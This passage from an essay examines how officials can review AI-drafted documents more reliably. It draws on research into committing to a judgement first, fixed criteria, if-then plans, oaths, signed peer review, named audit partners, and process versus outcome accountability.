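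Whether committing to a judgement before reading the draft improves a reviewer's decisions therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that committing first lowers her acceptance rate by 5 percentage points for right statements and 15 for wrong ones. In a draft with 90 right statements and 10 wrong ones, she would reject 4.5 more right statements and catch only 1.5 more wrong ones, on average. If both mistakes were equally harmful, committing first would improve her decisions only if more than a quarter of the draft's statements were wrong.

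In document review, however, the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Doubting a sound citation takes a few minutes of searching, while accepting an invented one can make a minister lose the whole policy. If the second mistake is ten times as harmful as the first, the harm prevented by the 1.5 additional catches is more than three times the harm done by the 4.5 false alarms. This holds only if the reviewer checks a source when she disagrees with the draft. If she simply substitutes her own answer, she may replace correct text with an error.

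Forming an independent judgement first does not fully protect people from bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert whose first estimate was right switched to a wrong one on the AI's advice. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and more when they were short of time.

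Everyone in that experiment judged alone first, so it cannot show whether this order works better than the reverse. An expert may also remember little of an estimate she made two weeks ago, so a reviewer should keep her notes beside her while she reads the draft.

Researchers often measure how far someone moves towards advice as

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

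For example, suppose an official expects a regulation to affect 200 firms, reads 400 in the draft, and settles on 300. Her weight of advice is (300 − 200) ÷ (400 − 200), or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. Moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. Moving halfway makes no sense for a citation, which either exists or does not. Even for the number of firms, the official would do better to find out where the draft's 400 came from.

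Writing an answer first can also make the reviewer too attached to it. Carlson and Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case and 122 others a mock criminal case, after showing them a video made for Wisconsin jurors that warned against hasty conclusions. A tentative leaning towards one side still biased how the students interpreted new evidence, according to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*. A reviewer can develop such a leaning without writing anything down, so refusing to commit is not a reliable defence against it.

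Writing down how one could be wrong may be a better defence. In *Prime Suspect*, another 2009 paper by O'Brien, people who named a suspect partway through a police file became biased towards evidence of that person's guilt. Asking them to also consider why they might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to think of more suspects did not. A reviewer who records a first answer should therefore also write down what would change her mind.

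She should also keep the note private at first. In the 1989 experiment, stating a position did not make people think less flexibly if they didn't have to defend it to anyone. Keeping the note from her staff also makes it harder for them to tailor their reports to it. "Multiple advocacy", the political scientist Alexander George's proposal for structured debate among advocates from different parts of an organisation, works similarly. According to Psych Safety's summary, one crucial ingredient is that participants do not know what the top leaders think.

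### Fixing the criteria before seeing the candidate

People can also reach the verdict they want by changing what counts as good. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate had experience on the street and the other had formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the man had. They could accept that the woman was educated, for example, and still prefer the man by deciding that experience mattered more. When participants committed to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared.

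The study involved hypothetical candidates and a familiar prejudice, and nobody knows how strongly people favour AI-drafted text in this way. But the same mechanism could easily apply to AI drafts. They are usually well organised, grammatical and apparently thorough, so a reviewer who has not decided what matters may conclude that these qualities are what matter. If she then finds that a draft's references are invented, she may decide that references are not very important.

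South Africa's Department of Home Affairs claimed that fake references had not affected its immigration policy. That is easier to believe after the fakes were found than before. If the department had written beforehand that every factual claim needed a source that someone had opened, it would at least have had to explain why it was dropping the requirement.

Criteria need to be specific enough for a draft to fail them. For example, someone other than the drafter can test whether "a small landlord can tell from the first two pages whether the regulation applies to him." Almost any draft would meet a criterion like "the regulation should be clear and evidence-based."

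A list of criteria can also give false reassurance if the reviewer treats it as complete. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found something similar when a language model checked computer code for security flaws. The model examined 30 pairs of functions, each containing a flawed function and its repaired version. Without help, it judged both functions correctly in ten pairs. With notes from a code-analysis program as a checklist, it managed only five or six, because it declared more functions safe once it had completed the list. This was a small preliminary test of a machine, so it is weak evidence about people, but the danger is familiar from filling in forms. A reviewer can leave one line blank for the most serious problem that her list did not anticipate.

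### Deciding in advance when to look something up

A reviewer can set good criteria and still not check the draft against them. To help people act on their intentions, the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that they form "implementation intentions", which are plans of the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". For example, a reviewer could replace the goal "I will check the sources carefully" with the plan "If a statistic supports a provision, then I will open its source before reading on", which specifies when to act and what to do.

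Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of if-then plans, which can be as short as one sentence, in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

Later reviews suggest smaller benefits. Bélanger-Gravel, Godin and Amireault (2013) looked only at physical activity and found an effect of 0.31 immediately after the intervention and 0.24 at follow-up. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) pooled 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people were strongly motivated and when people rehearsed them. Published research probably exaggerates the benefit of plans somewhat, as it does for accountability. Much of it also concerns exercise, diet and similar habits. People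 usually know whether they have done these things, which is less true of proofreading.

The number of plans also matters. Dalton and Spiller, in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), found that planning helped people who had one goal but not people who had several, apparently because making several plans showed people how hard it would be to carry them all out. A reviewer with three if-then rules may therefore check more than a reviewer with twenty.

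The "if" part has to be something the reviewer can see on the page. "If something looks wrong, I will check it" is nearly useless against fabricated references, because they look right. A citation, a percentage or a term with a special legal meaning is a better trigger, because it is just as easy to spot when the text is wrong as when it is right.

Assurances deserve particular attention. In Liu and Gao's main experiments, false notes claiming that a safety check existed reduced the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes claiming that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and often found it. Telling the models to distrust the notes did not reliably help. Verifying each claim separately improved accuracy by 12 points for one model, with a smaller and uncertain gain for another. People may behave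 differently, but they too would have less reason to look for a check if told it exists than if told it is missing. A sensible rule for a signatory is therefore "If the draft says that it complies with another law, I will open that law."

### Reviewing a long document

A reviewer can write down her own diagnosis or percentage before seeing the AI's, because either fits on one line. She can't do the same for a 60-page regulation without drafting it herself, which would defeat the purpose of using AI. But before reading the draft, she can still write down her answers to the few questions that matter most to her decision to sign. None of the experiments described above tested this, so the case for it is an argument by analogy.

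Even a careful reader of a fluent draft may not notice what is missing, because she responds to what is on the page. If she writes down what to look for before reading, she can also check for provisions that the drafter left out.

Suppose an official has to sign a colleague's AI-drafted regulation on lifts in apartment buildings. Before opening the draft or reading a summary, she spends twenty minutes writing the following notes.

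| Provision | What it should say | What would make her refuse to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings covered | Every apartment building with a passenger lift, whoever owns it | An exemption for publicly owned buildings |
| Who inspects | An engineer with no financial tie to the firm that maintains the lift, once a year | A maintenance firm can inspect its own work |
| After a failed inspection | The inspector takes the lift out of service the same day | The lift can keep running while the owner appeals |

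She adds two rules. If a provision uses a defined term, she will read the definition before going on. If a study or figure supports one of her three provisions, she will open the source.

The draft covers every building she had in mind. It then requires an annual inspection by "a competent person", which sounds sensible, and she might ordinarily have moved on. Following her rule, she checks the definitions forty pages later and finds that "competent person" includes employees of the maintenance firm. This is one of the findings she had said would make her refuse, so she returns the draft without having to decide, with a deadline approaching, whether the problem is serious enough.

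The draft also requires inspections every six months for lifts more than 25 years old, which she had not considered. It cites a study of accidents, so she opens the study and finds that older lifts do fail more often. She changes her note and writes down why. Without that record, she could not later tell whether she had changed her mind because of the evidence or because the draft sounded reasonable.

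Her method will miss an invented reference that supports some other provision, so someone still has to check a random sample of the references. It also covers only the problems she knew enough to anticipate, and a lift engineer might have chosen three different provisions. If she is unsure which provisions matter, she should ask a lift engineer before she opens the draft, because once she has opened it, its headings will influence her choice.

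The notes are also much less useful if her colleague used them to instruct the AI. The draft would then match her wishes because she had supplied them, so the match would be little evidence that the regulation was any good. In that case she needs a second set of questions that the drafter has not seen, such as how a landlord who wanted to avoid inspections would read the text.

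## Do signatures and oaths make people check more carefully?

Organisations can ask whoever approves AI-drafted text to sign an attestation, a statement that they have read the text, checked it or take responsibility for it. Signing might make approvers more honest, so that they report problems they already know about. It might also make them more careful, so that they find problems they didn't know about. Most of the research is about honesty, but catching invented references mostly requires care, because the officials who approve the text rarely know it contains any.

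### Signing at the top of the form

People usually sign a tax return after filling it in. By then, anyone who wanted to cheat has already done so and has probably found an excuse. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, proposed that signing first would remind people of their moral standards in time to affect what they report.

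In their first experiment, 101 students and university employees solved number puzzles for a dollar each, then reported on a mock tax form how many they had solved. The researchers could secretly match each form to the person's worksheet. Among those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their score, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. A second experiment with 60 people gave a similar result. The third used 13,488 forms from a car insurance company, whose customers could lower their premiums by under-reporting their mileage. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 2,428 miles (about 10%) more per car than those who signed at the bottom.

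Governments around the world tried to put the idea into practice. Five of the original authors and two other researchers later reported that it did not work. Their paper, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), described six new experiments with 5,794 people in total. The largest laboratory experiment repeated the original puzzle task with 1,235 people. Signing at the top had no detectable effect on how many people cheated, how much they cheated or what travel expenses they claimed.

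Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Before the experiment began, the average mileage of the cars in the two groups already differed by about 15,300 miles, more than six times the effect the 2012 paper reported. Random assignment of so many customers would almost never produce a gap that large. They suggested that the randomisation had failed, and they posted the data online.

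In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, showed from the posted file that the data were fabricated. The distances were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, whereas real drivers' distances cluster around typical values and very few are close to 50,000. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*, a page where the paper's authors can account for its data. In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the data from the first puzzle experiment.

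So an organisation has no good reason to expect that moving the signature box will have any effect. The replications don't settle whether it should have a signature box at all, because they mostly compared signing first with signing last. Kristal and colleagues said they had too little evidence to compare signing with not signing.

Even if the 2012 results had been sound, they would have provided little evidence about whether signing makes people check more carefully. Participants in the puzzle experiments signed a declaration that they had "carefully examined this return", which is very close to what an organisation might ask of someone approving an AI draft. But the researchers measured only whether people claimed too much money, not whether they had examined the form.

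### Which oaths make people more honest

The best evidence on honesty comes from a much larger experiment, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), which tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*.

Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers quickly, then reported their earnings. The researchers deducted 35% of the reported amount as a tax and gave it to the Red Cross. Nobody faced a penalty for lying, but the temptation was small because the average participant earned 49 pence and could keep about 17 pence more by reporting nothing.

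One group took no oath. The others committed to one of the 21 wordings, either before the sorting task or just before reporting their earnings, by ticking a box or retyping the words. On average, people who took an oath reported 86.2% of their income, compared with 82.3% for those who did not. The difference, 0.09 standard deviations, is very small by the usual standards in psychology. The effect looks larger in practical terms because most people were honest anyway, so the oaths could change the behaviour of only a minority.

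The table shows the results for some of the wordings.

| What people committed to | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Giving honest information in the study (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Giving honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The plain oath, adding that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
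| The plain oath, adding that dishonesty costs the Red Cross money | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| The plain oath, adding "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| The plain oath, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The plain oath, adding a wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths raised the reported share by a statistically reliable amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most successful oath named the exact act in which people might cheat and cut the tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Solemn language and appeals to character did little. The behavioural economist Shaul Shalvi, who was not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* that "subtle hints are not sufficient".

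The ranking of the wordings is less certain than it looks in the table. None of the 20 more elaborate oaths was reliably better than the plain one once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Specific wording is therefore a reasonable choice, but the experiment does not prove that it is superior. The 34 collaborators who forecast the results failed to pick the best oath, and their predicted ranking had almost no correlation with the real one (0.07), so an organisation's lawyers are unlikely to do much better by choosing the wording that sounds most impressive.

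On average, retyping an oath worked no better than ticking a box, but it seemed to strengthen the most specific oath. People who retyped that oath reported 12.6 percentage points more of their income than the group without an oath, compared with 5.0 points more for those who ticked a box. Oaths also worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting their income than before the sorting task.

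Smaller studies also suggest that oaths reduce dishonesty. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an average reduction of 0.13 standard deviations across several experiments, although in one of them the oath made people more dishonest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 41% of messages from future managers who had the chance to sign a truth-telling oath were dishonest, compared with 56% from the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

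### Why honesty is not the same as care

In the tax game, an honest participant had nothing to look up, because the screen had just shown her what she had earned. An official who signs a reference list in good faith is not tempted to lie about the references, because she does not know which of them are false and would have to look them up to find out.

Zickfeld and colleagues collected some data that might reflect carelessness. They excluded 720 people who reported more income than they had earned, which meant paying more tax. Some may have been feeling generous, but many had probably misremembered or mistyped the figure. Excluding them made sense in a study of cheating, but they would have been among the most interesting participants in a study of how carefully people check.

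People who spent longer reporting their income tended to be less honest, perhaps because it takes time to decide how much to lie. The researchers' analysis suggests that oaths made people more honest partly by shortening this step. Catching an invented reference, by contrast, takes the signatory longer than just signing.

*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* reports an experiment that measured effort and honesty separately. Online workers had to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads. The researchers could not see the coins, but they could identify "shirkers", who answered too quickly to have flipped a coin ten times. An oath to tell the truth reduced the number of big lies but did not reduce shirking. A coin flip takes a few seconds, so an oath that does not get people to do even that seems unlikely to get them to check 67 references. However, the workers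 had sworn only to tell the truth. An oath to do the task properly might have had more effect on shirking.

### Signed peer review

Peer review offers a closer test. Scientific journals ask outside experts to look for weaknesses in a paper before publishing it, usually without telling the authors who the experts are. Some editors have hoped that reviewers who had to sign their reports would do a better job.

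In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, randomly choosing which ones had to sign their reports, and 221 sent reports back. The two groups who signed commented on an average of 1.7 and 1.8 of the weaknesses, while those who did not sign averaged between 1.9 and 2.1. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and they provided no evidence that signing helped.

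This experiment is unusually relevant to AI-drafted documents because the reviewers had to find errors that somebody else had put in a plausible text. Experts who knew the subject missed about three-quarters of them. However, the planted errors were weaknesses in a study, which take judgement to spot. A signature might do more to make people look up references, which takes only patience.

A year later, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, asked some *BMJ* reviewers of real manuscripts to identify themselves to the authors. Most agreed, although the request made reviewers more likely to decline the work. The quality of the reviews was no different.

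van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, went further. By this time the *BMJ* sent all its reviewers' signed reports to the authors. The researchers told half of the reviewers that if the journal published the paper, it might also post their report on its website. Reviewers learned this after agreeing to take part but before starting their review, which according to the laboratory research is the right time to learn that one will have an audience.

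Two editors, who did not know which reviewers had been warned that their reports might be published, scored each of the 471 reports from 1 to 5. Reports from warned reviewers averaged 3.40, and the others averaged 3.36. The journal had decided beforehand that a difference below 0.4 would not matter to an editor. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.17, so the trial ruled out a useful improvement in the average score.

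Reviewers whose reports might appear online spent longer on them, at 182 minutes compared with 157. Nobody recorded how they used the extra 25 minutes. They might have reread the paper or polished their sentences for public readers. Editors did not find their reports any more useful. An organisation that judges a new attestation by how long people take to sign could therefore wrongly conclude that the attestation has improved their work.

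For papers that the journal eventually accepted, whose reviews were going online, the editors scored the reviews 0.29 points higher if the reviewer had received the warning. This is weak evidence that the warning improved reviews, because it was one of many comparisons, the papers' authors saw no such difference, and reviewers could not have known which papers the journal would accept. Among the papers that reviewers themselves recommended for acceptance, the difference was only 0.10 and could easily have been chance.

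The refusals need similar caution, since the trial cannot show how many reviewers stayed away because of the publicity. Any who did may have been the ones it would have affected most. Of the 1,039 reviewers the journal approached, 55% declined, most often saying they were too busy, all before learning which group they would be in. Nobody dropped out after learning that their report might go online.

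Godlee later counted five trials of open review, four of which found no difference in quality. She still supported signing, largely on ethical grounds, because authors ought to know who has judged them. Van Rooyen and colleagues came to much the same view. That is a good reason to have signatures even if they don't help catch errors.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which accountability made people think harder. One explanation is that even "anonymous" reviewers were already accountable to a well-informed editor, who knew who they were and could stop inviting them. Signing only extended that accountability to a further audience. Another explanation is that reviewers missed the weaknesses because they lacked time or particular skills, which signing could not give them. If the first explanation is right, a signature might have more effect on an official whom nobody is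 currently watching, provided that somebody then reads what she signed.

### Naming the audit partner

Auditing resembles the approval of AI drafts in a different way. The partner who leads an audit is responsible for checking a company's accounts, but more junior colleagues do most of the work, and she has to decide whether to rely on it. For a long time, British and American audit reports carried only the firm's name.

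Britain began requiring audit partners to sign in their own names for financial years ending from April 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audit quality then improved on several measures. Companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look better, and fewer companies only just reached an earnings target. Auditors also issued more qualified opinions, which warn readers about a problem in the accounts. Audits became more expensive, which may be because partners did more work, but they may also have charged for the extra risk to their reputations.

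The United States introduced a milder rule in 2017. The audit firm names the partner on a separate form filed with the regulator, but the partner does not personally sign the audit report. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared companies affected by the rule with unaffected companies, before and after it took effect. They found no convincing evidence that the rule had improved audits in its first year.

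There are at least three plausible reasons for the difference. Signing one's own name on a report may feel more personal than appearing on a form that a colleague files. American partners also had less to gain from extra scrutiny, because they already faced regular inspections and a serious risk of lawsuits from investors. Finally, the British result may be partly due to timing, because the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to become more cautious. Comparisons with other companies can remove only some of that influence.

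It is hard to say how much each of these matters because the two countries changed different things at different times. The studies cannot show that a signature works and a form does not. Neither study tested a signature that nobody would follow up. Investors, clients and regulators see an audit partner's name and can connect her with a company that later collapses, so the British study may have measured the effect of that audience at least as much as the effect of signing.

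### Saying that one has read it

People can easily attest to having read something they haven't. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy by choosing a quicker way to join. The terms of service would have taken an average reader 15 to 17 minutes, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. About 98% of the students missed a clause requiring users to give up their first-born child as payment.

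The students were agreeing to terms, which is not quite the same as certifying that they had read them. They also had little reason to read them, since they could not negotiate and most people assume, usually correctly, that the small print will never affect them. An official has a duty to review what she approves, and her colleagues and the public may rely on that review, so she would presumably spend more than 51 seconds reading.

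But her situation may become more like theirs as the statement becomes routine. If every document she handles carries the words "I have read and approved this text", signing is just how she gets it off her desk. She may also believe the statement is true, because everybody uses it to mean that they have looked through the text and have no objection. A careful reader could have found the first-born clause, but someone can read every word of a bibliography, truthfully say she has read it, and still not know that six of the works do not exist.

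### What a signature adds when nobody will ask about it

A signature identifies the signatory, which could be useful later if something goes wrong and people want to know whom to ask. It can affect how she reads the draft now only if she thinks she might be questioned. A lawyer who signs an American court filing has some reason to think so, because under Rule 11 her signature certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can impose sanctions if she didn't. An official who has signed hundreds of policies without ever being asked about her sources has much less reason to think so.

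A signature can also affect how carefully other people read. Suppose two reviewers would each find a quarter of the errors in a draft, roughly as the medical reviewers did, and each finds errors independently of the other. Together they would find 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, of the errors. If the second reviewer sees the first one's attestation and decides not to check, they would find only 25%. The signature would then leave more errors in the document, even though nobody had been dishonest. No experiment has measured how often this happens with AI drafts, though it may have happened with South Africa's policy.

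The honesty research does suggest that an attestation could prompt some checking, even without an audience, if it states specifically what the signer did. Most people dislike telling a specific lie, and oaths appear to strengthen that reluctance slightly. An honest official has to open the references before she can sign "I opened references 4, 19 and 52, and each one supports the sentence that cites it." "I take responsibility for this document" gives her no such reason to check, because it becomes true when she signs it, even if she has read nothing.

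This is an inference from experiments on tax and coins, and nobody seems to have tested it on people approving documents. It would also work only on officials who mind lying. In the tax game, 18.5% of people under-reported their income even after taking the most effective oath, when about 17 pence was at stake. A busy official could save an hour by signing without opening the references, and nobody would find out unless someone else opened them.

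## Should signatories answer for how they checked or for how things turned out?

A signatory can answer for how she checked a document (process accountability), for how it turned out (outcome accountability) or for both (hybrid accountability). Psychologists who study judgement have mostly favoured process accountability, but Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found that forecasters made better predictions when they answered for outcomes.

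### The case for process accountability

Outcomes depend partly on luck. An official may sign a well-researched housing policy just before a recession ruins it, while her colleague signs a careless one just before a boom. If both answer only for outcomes, she gets the blame and he gets the credit. Under process accountability, they answer for how carefully they checked the work, which they can control.

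Process accountability also gives people some idea of what to do. Chang and colleagues quote the psychologists Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes another argument, that people who must deliver results can become too stressed to think flexibly. People who answer for process know they are safe as long as they can defend their method.

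In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates tested the two kinds of accountability in an experiment that Potter (1998) describes in *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality*. Participants read background facts about a person, some useful and some not, and estimated how likely that person was to hold a particular attitude. One group expected an interview about how and why they had used the information. Another expected to learn how accurate they had been, with a prize for the top five. A third group answered anonymously.

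Participants who expected the interview were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often things were true. But they were worse at distinguishing people who held the attitude from those who did not, because they tended to use the useless facts along with the useful ones. This resembles the dilution effect that Tetlock and Boettger had found in accountable students.

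Someone can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. If 60% of people hold an attitude, a participant who says "60%" about everyone is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the people who hold it from those who don't. A signatory would be in the same position if she knew that about one in twenty AI-generated references was fake but didn't know which ones.

Outcome accountability had only negative effects, even compared with anonymity. It made people's judgements more erratic, so they gave widely varying probabilities in cases that had the same answer.

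But the comparison may have been unfair to outcome accountability. A prize for the top five is closer to payment than to accountability. Patil and colleagues point out that process groups in such experiments usually get an interview, which may make them feel that the researchers value their views, while outcome groups often get only a score or a bonus. Process groups also benefit from not knowing their audience's views, since researchers tend not to tell them which methods they consider good. Officials usually lack this benefit because they can look up the approved method in a manual.

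Later studies suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, where people could consider each piece of information separately. It had no such advantage when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Process accountability might therefore help officials check references, which they can look up one at a time, but it might help less with noticing that a definition on page 45 undermines a rule on page 5.

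van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, used eye-tracking to study a more complicated financial task and still found better decisions with a focus on process. He had been concerned that it might lead managers to spend too much attention on unimportant details. On the other side, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* is both the title and the main finding of another study.

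In Potter's own experiment, process accountability led to worse choices. Participants proposed solutions to a parking problem and picked the one they thought best. Those who had to justify how they came up with their solutions picked worse ones than both those who had to justify the solutions themselves and those who didn't have to justify anything. The experiment was a master's thesis and none of its predictions were confirmed, so this result would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

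### A tournament that favoured outcome accountability

Chang and colleagues ran their experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities, explained them in writing and could revise them until each question closed.

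Everyone took a 90-minute course that taught techniques such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for outcomes, process or both.

Forecasters who answered for outcomes received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those who answered for process received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it depended on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half depended on ratings from fellow forecasters. About eleven of them rated each explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied the course. The hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

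The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, it is

Brier score = (p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the forecaster gave to the two answers, and x is 1 for the answer that proved correct and 0 for the other. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)², or 0.125.

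The table shows how accurate each group was when the researchers averaged its members' forecasts.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.277 |
| Outcomes and process | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |
| Nothing (separate comparison) | 0.411 |

The difference between outcome and process accountability was modest. On two-answer questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer 63% would have a Brier score of about 0.277, and one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.330. Individual forecasters differed even less than these group averages. Those who answered for process were slightly less accurate by the Brier score, but not detectably so by another measure.

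The score for unaccountable forecasters is harder to interpret. They used a separate platform, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to this group as they did for the others. These forecasters also did not take the course, although that may not have mattered much, since people who answered for outcomes without taking it scored 0.269. But they received no feedback either, so the lack of accountability may not fully explain their poor score.

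The gap between outcome and process accountability grew over time. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those who answered for outcomes did better on later ones. The gap between the groups' combined forecasts also widened by an estimated 0.04 points between a question's first day and its last. Chang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who answer for outcomes can experiment and keep whatever works, while people who answer for process stay close to the approved method.

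In every group, forecasters who reported using the approved method more were more accurate. Yet forecasters with the strongest incentive to use it were less accurate than those judged only on results. One possible explanation is that good forecasters apply a guideline when it helps, whereas people who want a high process score also apply it when it doesn't.

Process accountability did make forecasters more useful to other people. Raters from outside the experiment read the forecasters' explanations and could then revise their own forecasts. They revised them 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group, and 85% of these revisions improved accuracy. At that rate, a thousand readings would produce about 90 improved forecasts with the process group's explanations and about 70 with the outcome group's.

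The process group's explanations persuaded more people to revise, but each of those revisions was no more valuable than the revisions prompted by other explanations. This suggests that a signatory's written account of what she checked could help the next reader, even if writing it does not improve her own judgement.

### Why signatories learn less from outcomes

The forecasters had ideal conditions for learning from their mistakes, because they answered many similar questions, each with a definite answer, and learned the results within months. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether outcome accountability would work as well for people with fewer chances to learn from feedback.

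Signatories have far fewer outcomes to be judged by. Suppose an official signs ten reports a year, and outsiders eventually discover a quarter of the serious errors in them. One in ten of her reports contains such an error if she is careless, and one in twenty if she is careful. After four years, the chance that she has no discovered errors is 36% if she is careless (0.975 to the power of 40) and 60% if she is careful (0.9875 to the power of 40). Neither she nor her superiors could tell from her record whether she was careful.

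The results of a policy are even harder to learn from. By the time they appear, the official may have changed jobs, and other events may have affected the results. Tetlock and Mellers list several such difficulties in judging intelligence analysts. A sound warning can look mistaken because the government acted on it and prevented the disaster. If an analyst predicts what a policy would achieve and the government does not adopt that policy, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

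These difficulties matter much less for errors in the text itself. Whether a reference exists does not depend on the economy, and someone can check it on the day the official signs. Outsiders found the fictitious references in South Africa's AI policy about two weeks after its publication. An organisation could therefore give its signatories feedback closer to what the forecasters get by checking a sample of documents soon after they are signed. The argument that it is unfair to judge people by outcomes is also weaker here, because the fault was already in the document when the official signed it. She may still have been unlucky in her drafter, or in which references she chose to check.

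### How process accountability turns into paperwork

Officials who know which methods their superiors approve of can use the acceptability heuristic to choose a method, just as they might to choose an opinion. Patil and colleagues describe how this gets worse as new employees learn the procedure as the way the organisation does things and eventually follow it without thinking. If something goes wrong, they can say that they followed the procedure, which gives them little reason to ask whether it is any good. Others only pretend to follow it, which sceptics call "cosmetic compliance".

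For example, a ministry might require officials to check ten references in every report and record the results on a form. In the first month, an official opens ten articles and reads the relevant pages. A year later, she pastes in ten links and ticks "verified" beside each one without reading the articles. The two forms look the same to a superior who does not open the links. She could also ask the chatbot that drafted the report to write her account of how she checked it.

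Tetlock and Mellers quote a 2007 directive that sets eight standards for American intelligence analysts. Analysts must, for example, describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations where appropriate. These requirements are sensible, but accuracy comes last on the list, with a caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish. Critics of process accountability worry that even under standards like these, analysts will spend their effort convincing superiors of their rigour instead of trying to understand the world. Colleagues who review the work may not notice, because they think alike or are afraid of someone senior.

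Defenders of process accountability reply that people game outcomes too. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they manipulated the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that analysts could similarly improve their accuracy scores by adding easy predictions. If a ministry penalised officials for each fictitious reference, they could protect themselves by signing reports with fewer references, which would be harder for others to check.

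A superior can also ask about process without using a form. In the tournament, raters judged whether an explanation helped them make a forecast, so forecasters could not earn a high rating just by reciting the course material. They also did not know exactly which kinds of behaviour counted towards their scores. A superior could similarly pick one source from a report and ask the official what is in it and why it supports the text. An official who had only pasted in the link would struggle to answer.

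The tone of the request may matter as well. Patil and colleagues contrast a demand to defend one's views with an invitation to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They expect people who feel trusted and competent to challenge poor procedures more readily. This is a hypothesis, and the tournament gives some reason to doubt even well-designed process accountability. Its designers took care to avoid a mindless checklist, but the process group was still less accurate than the outcome group.

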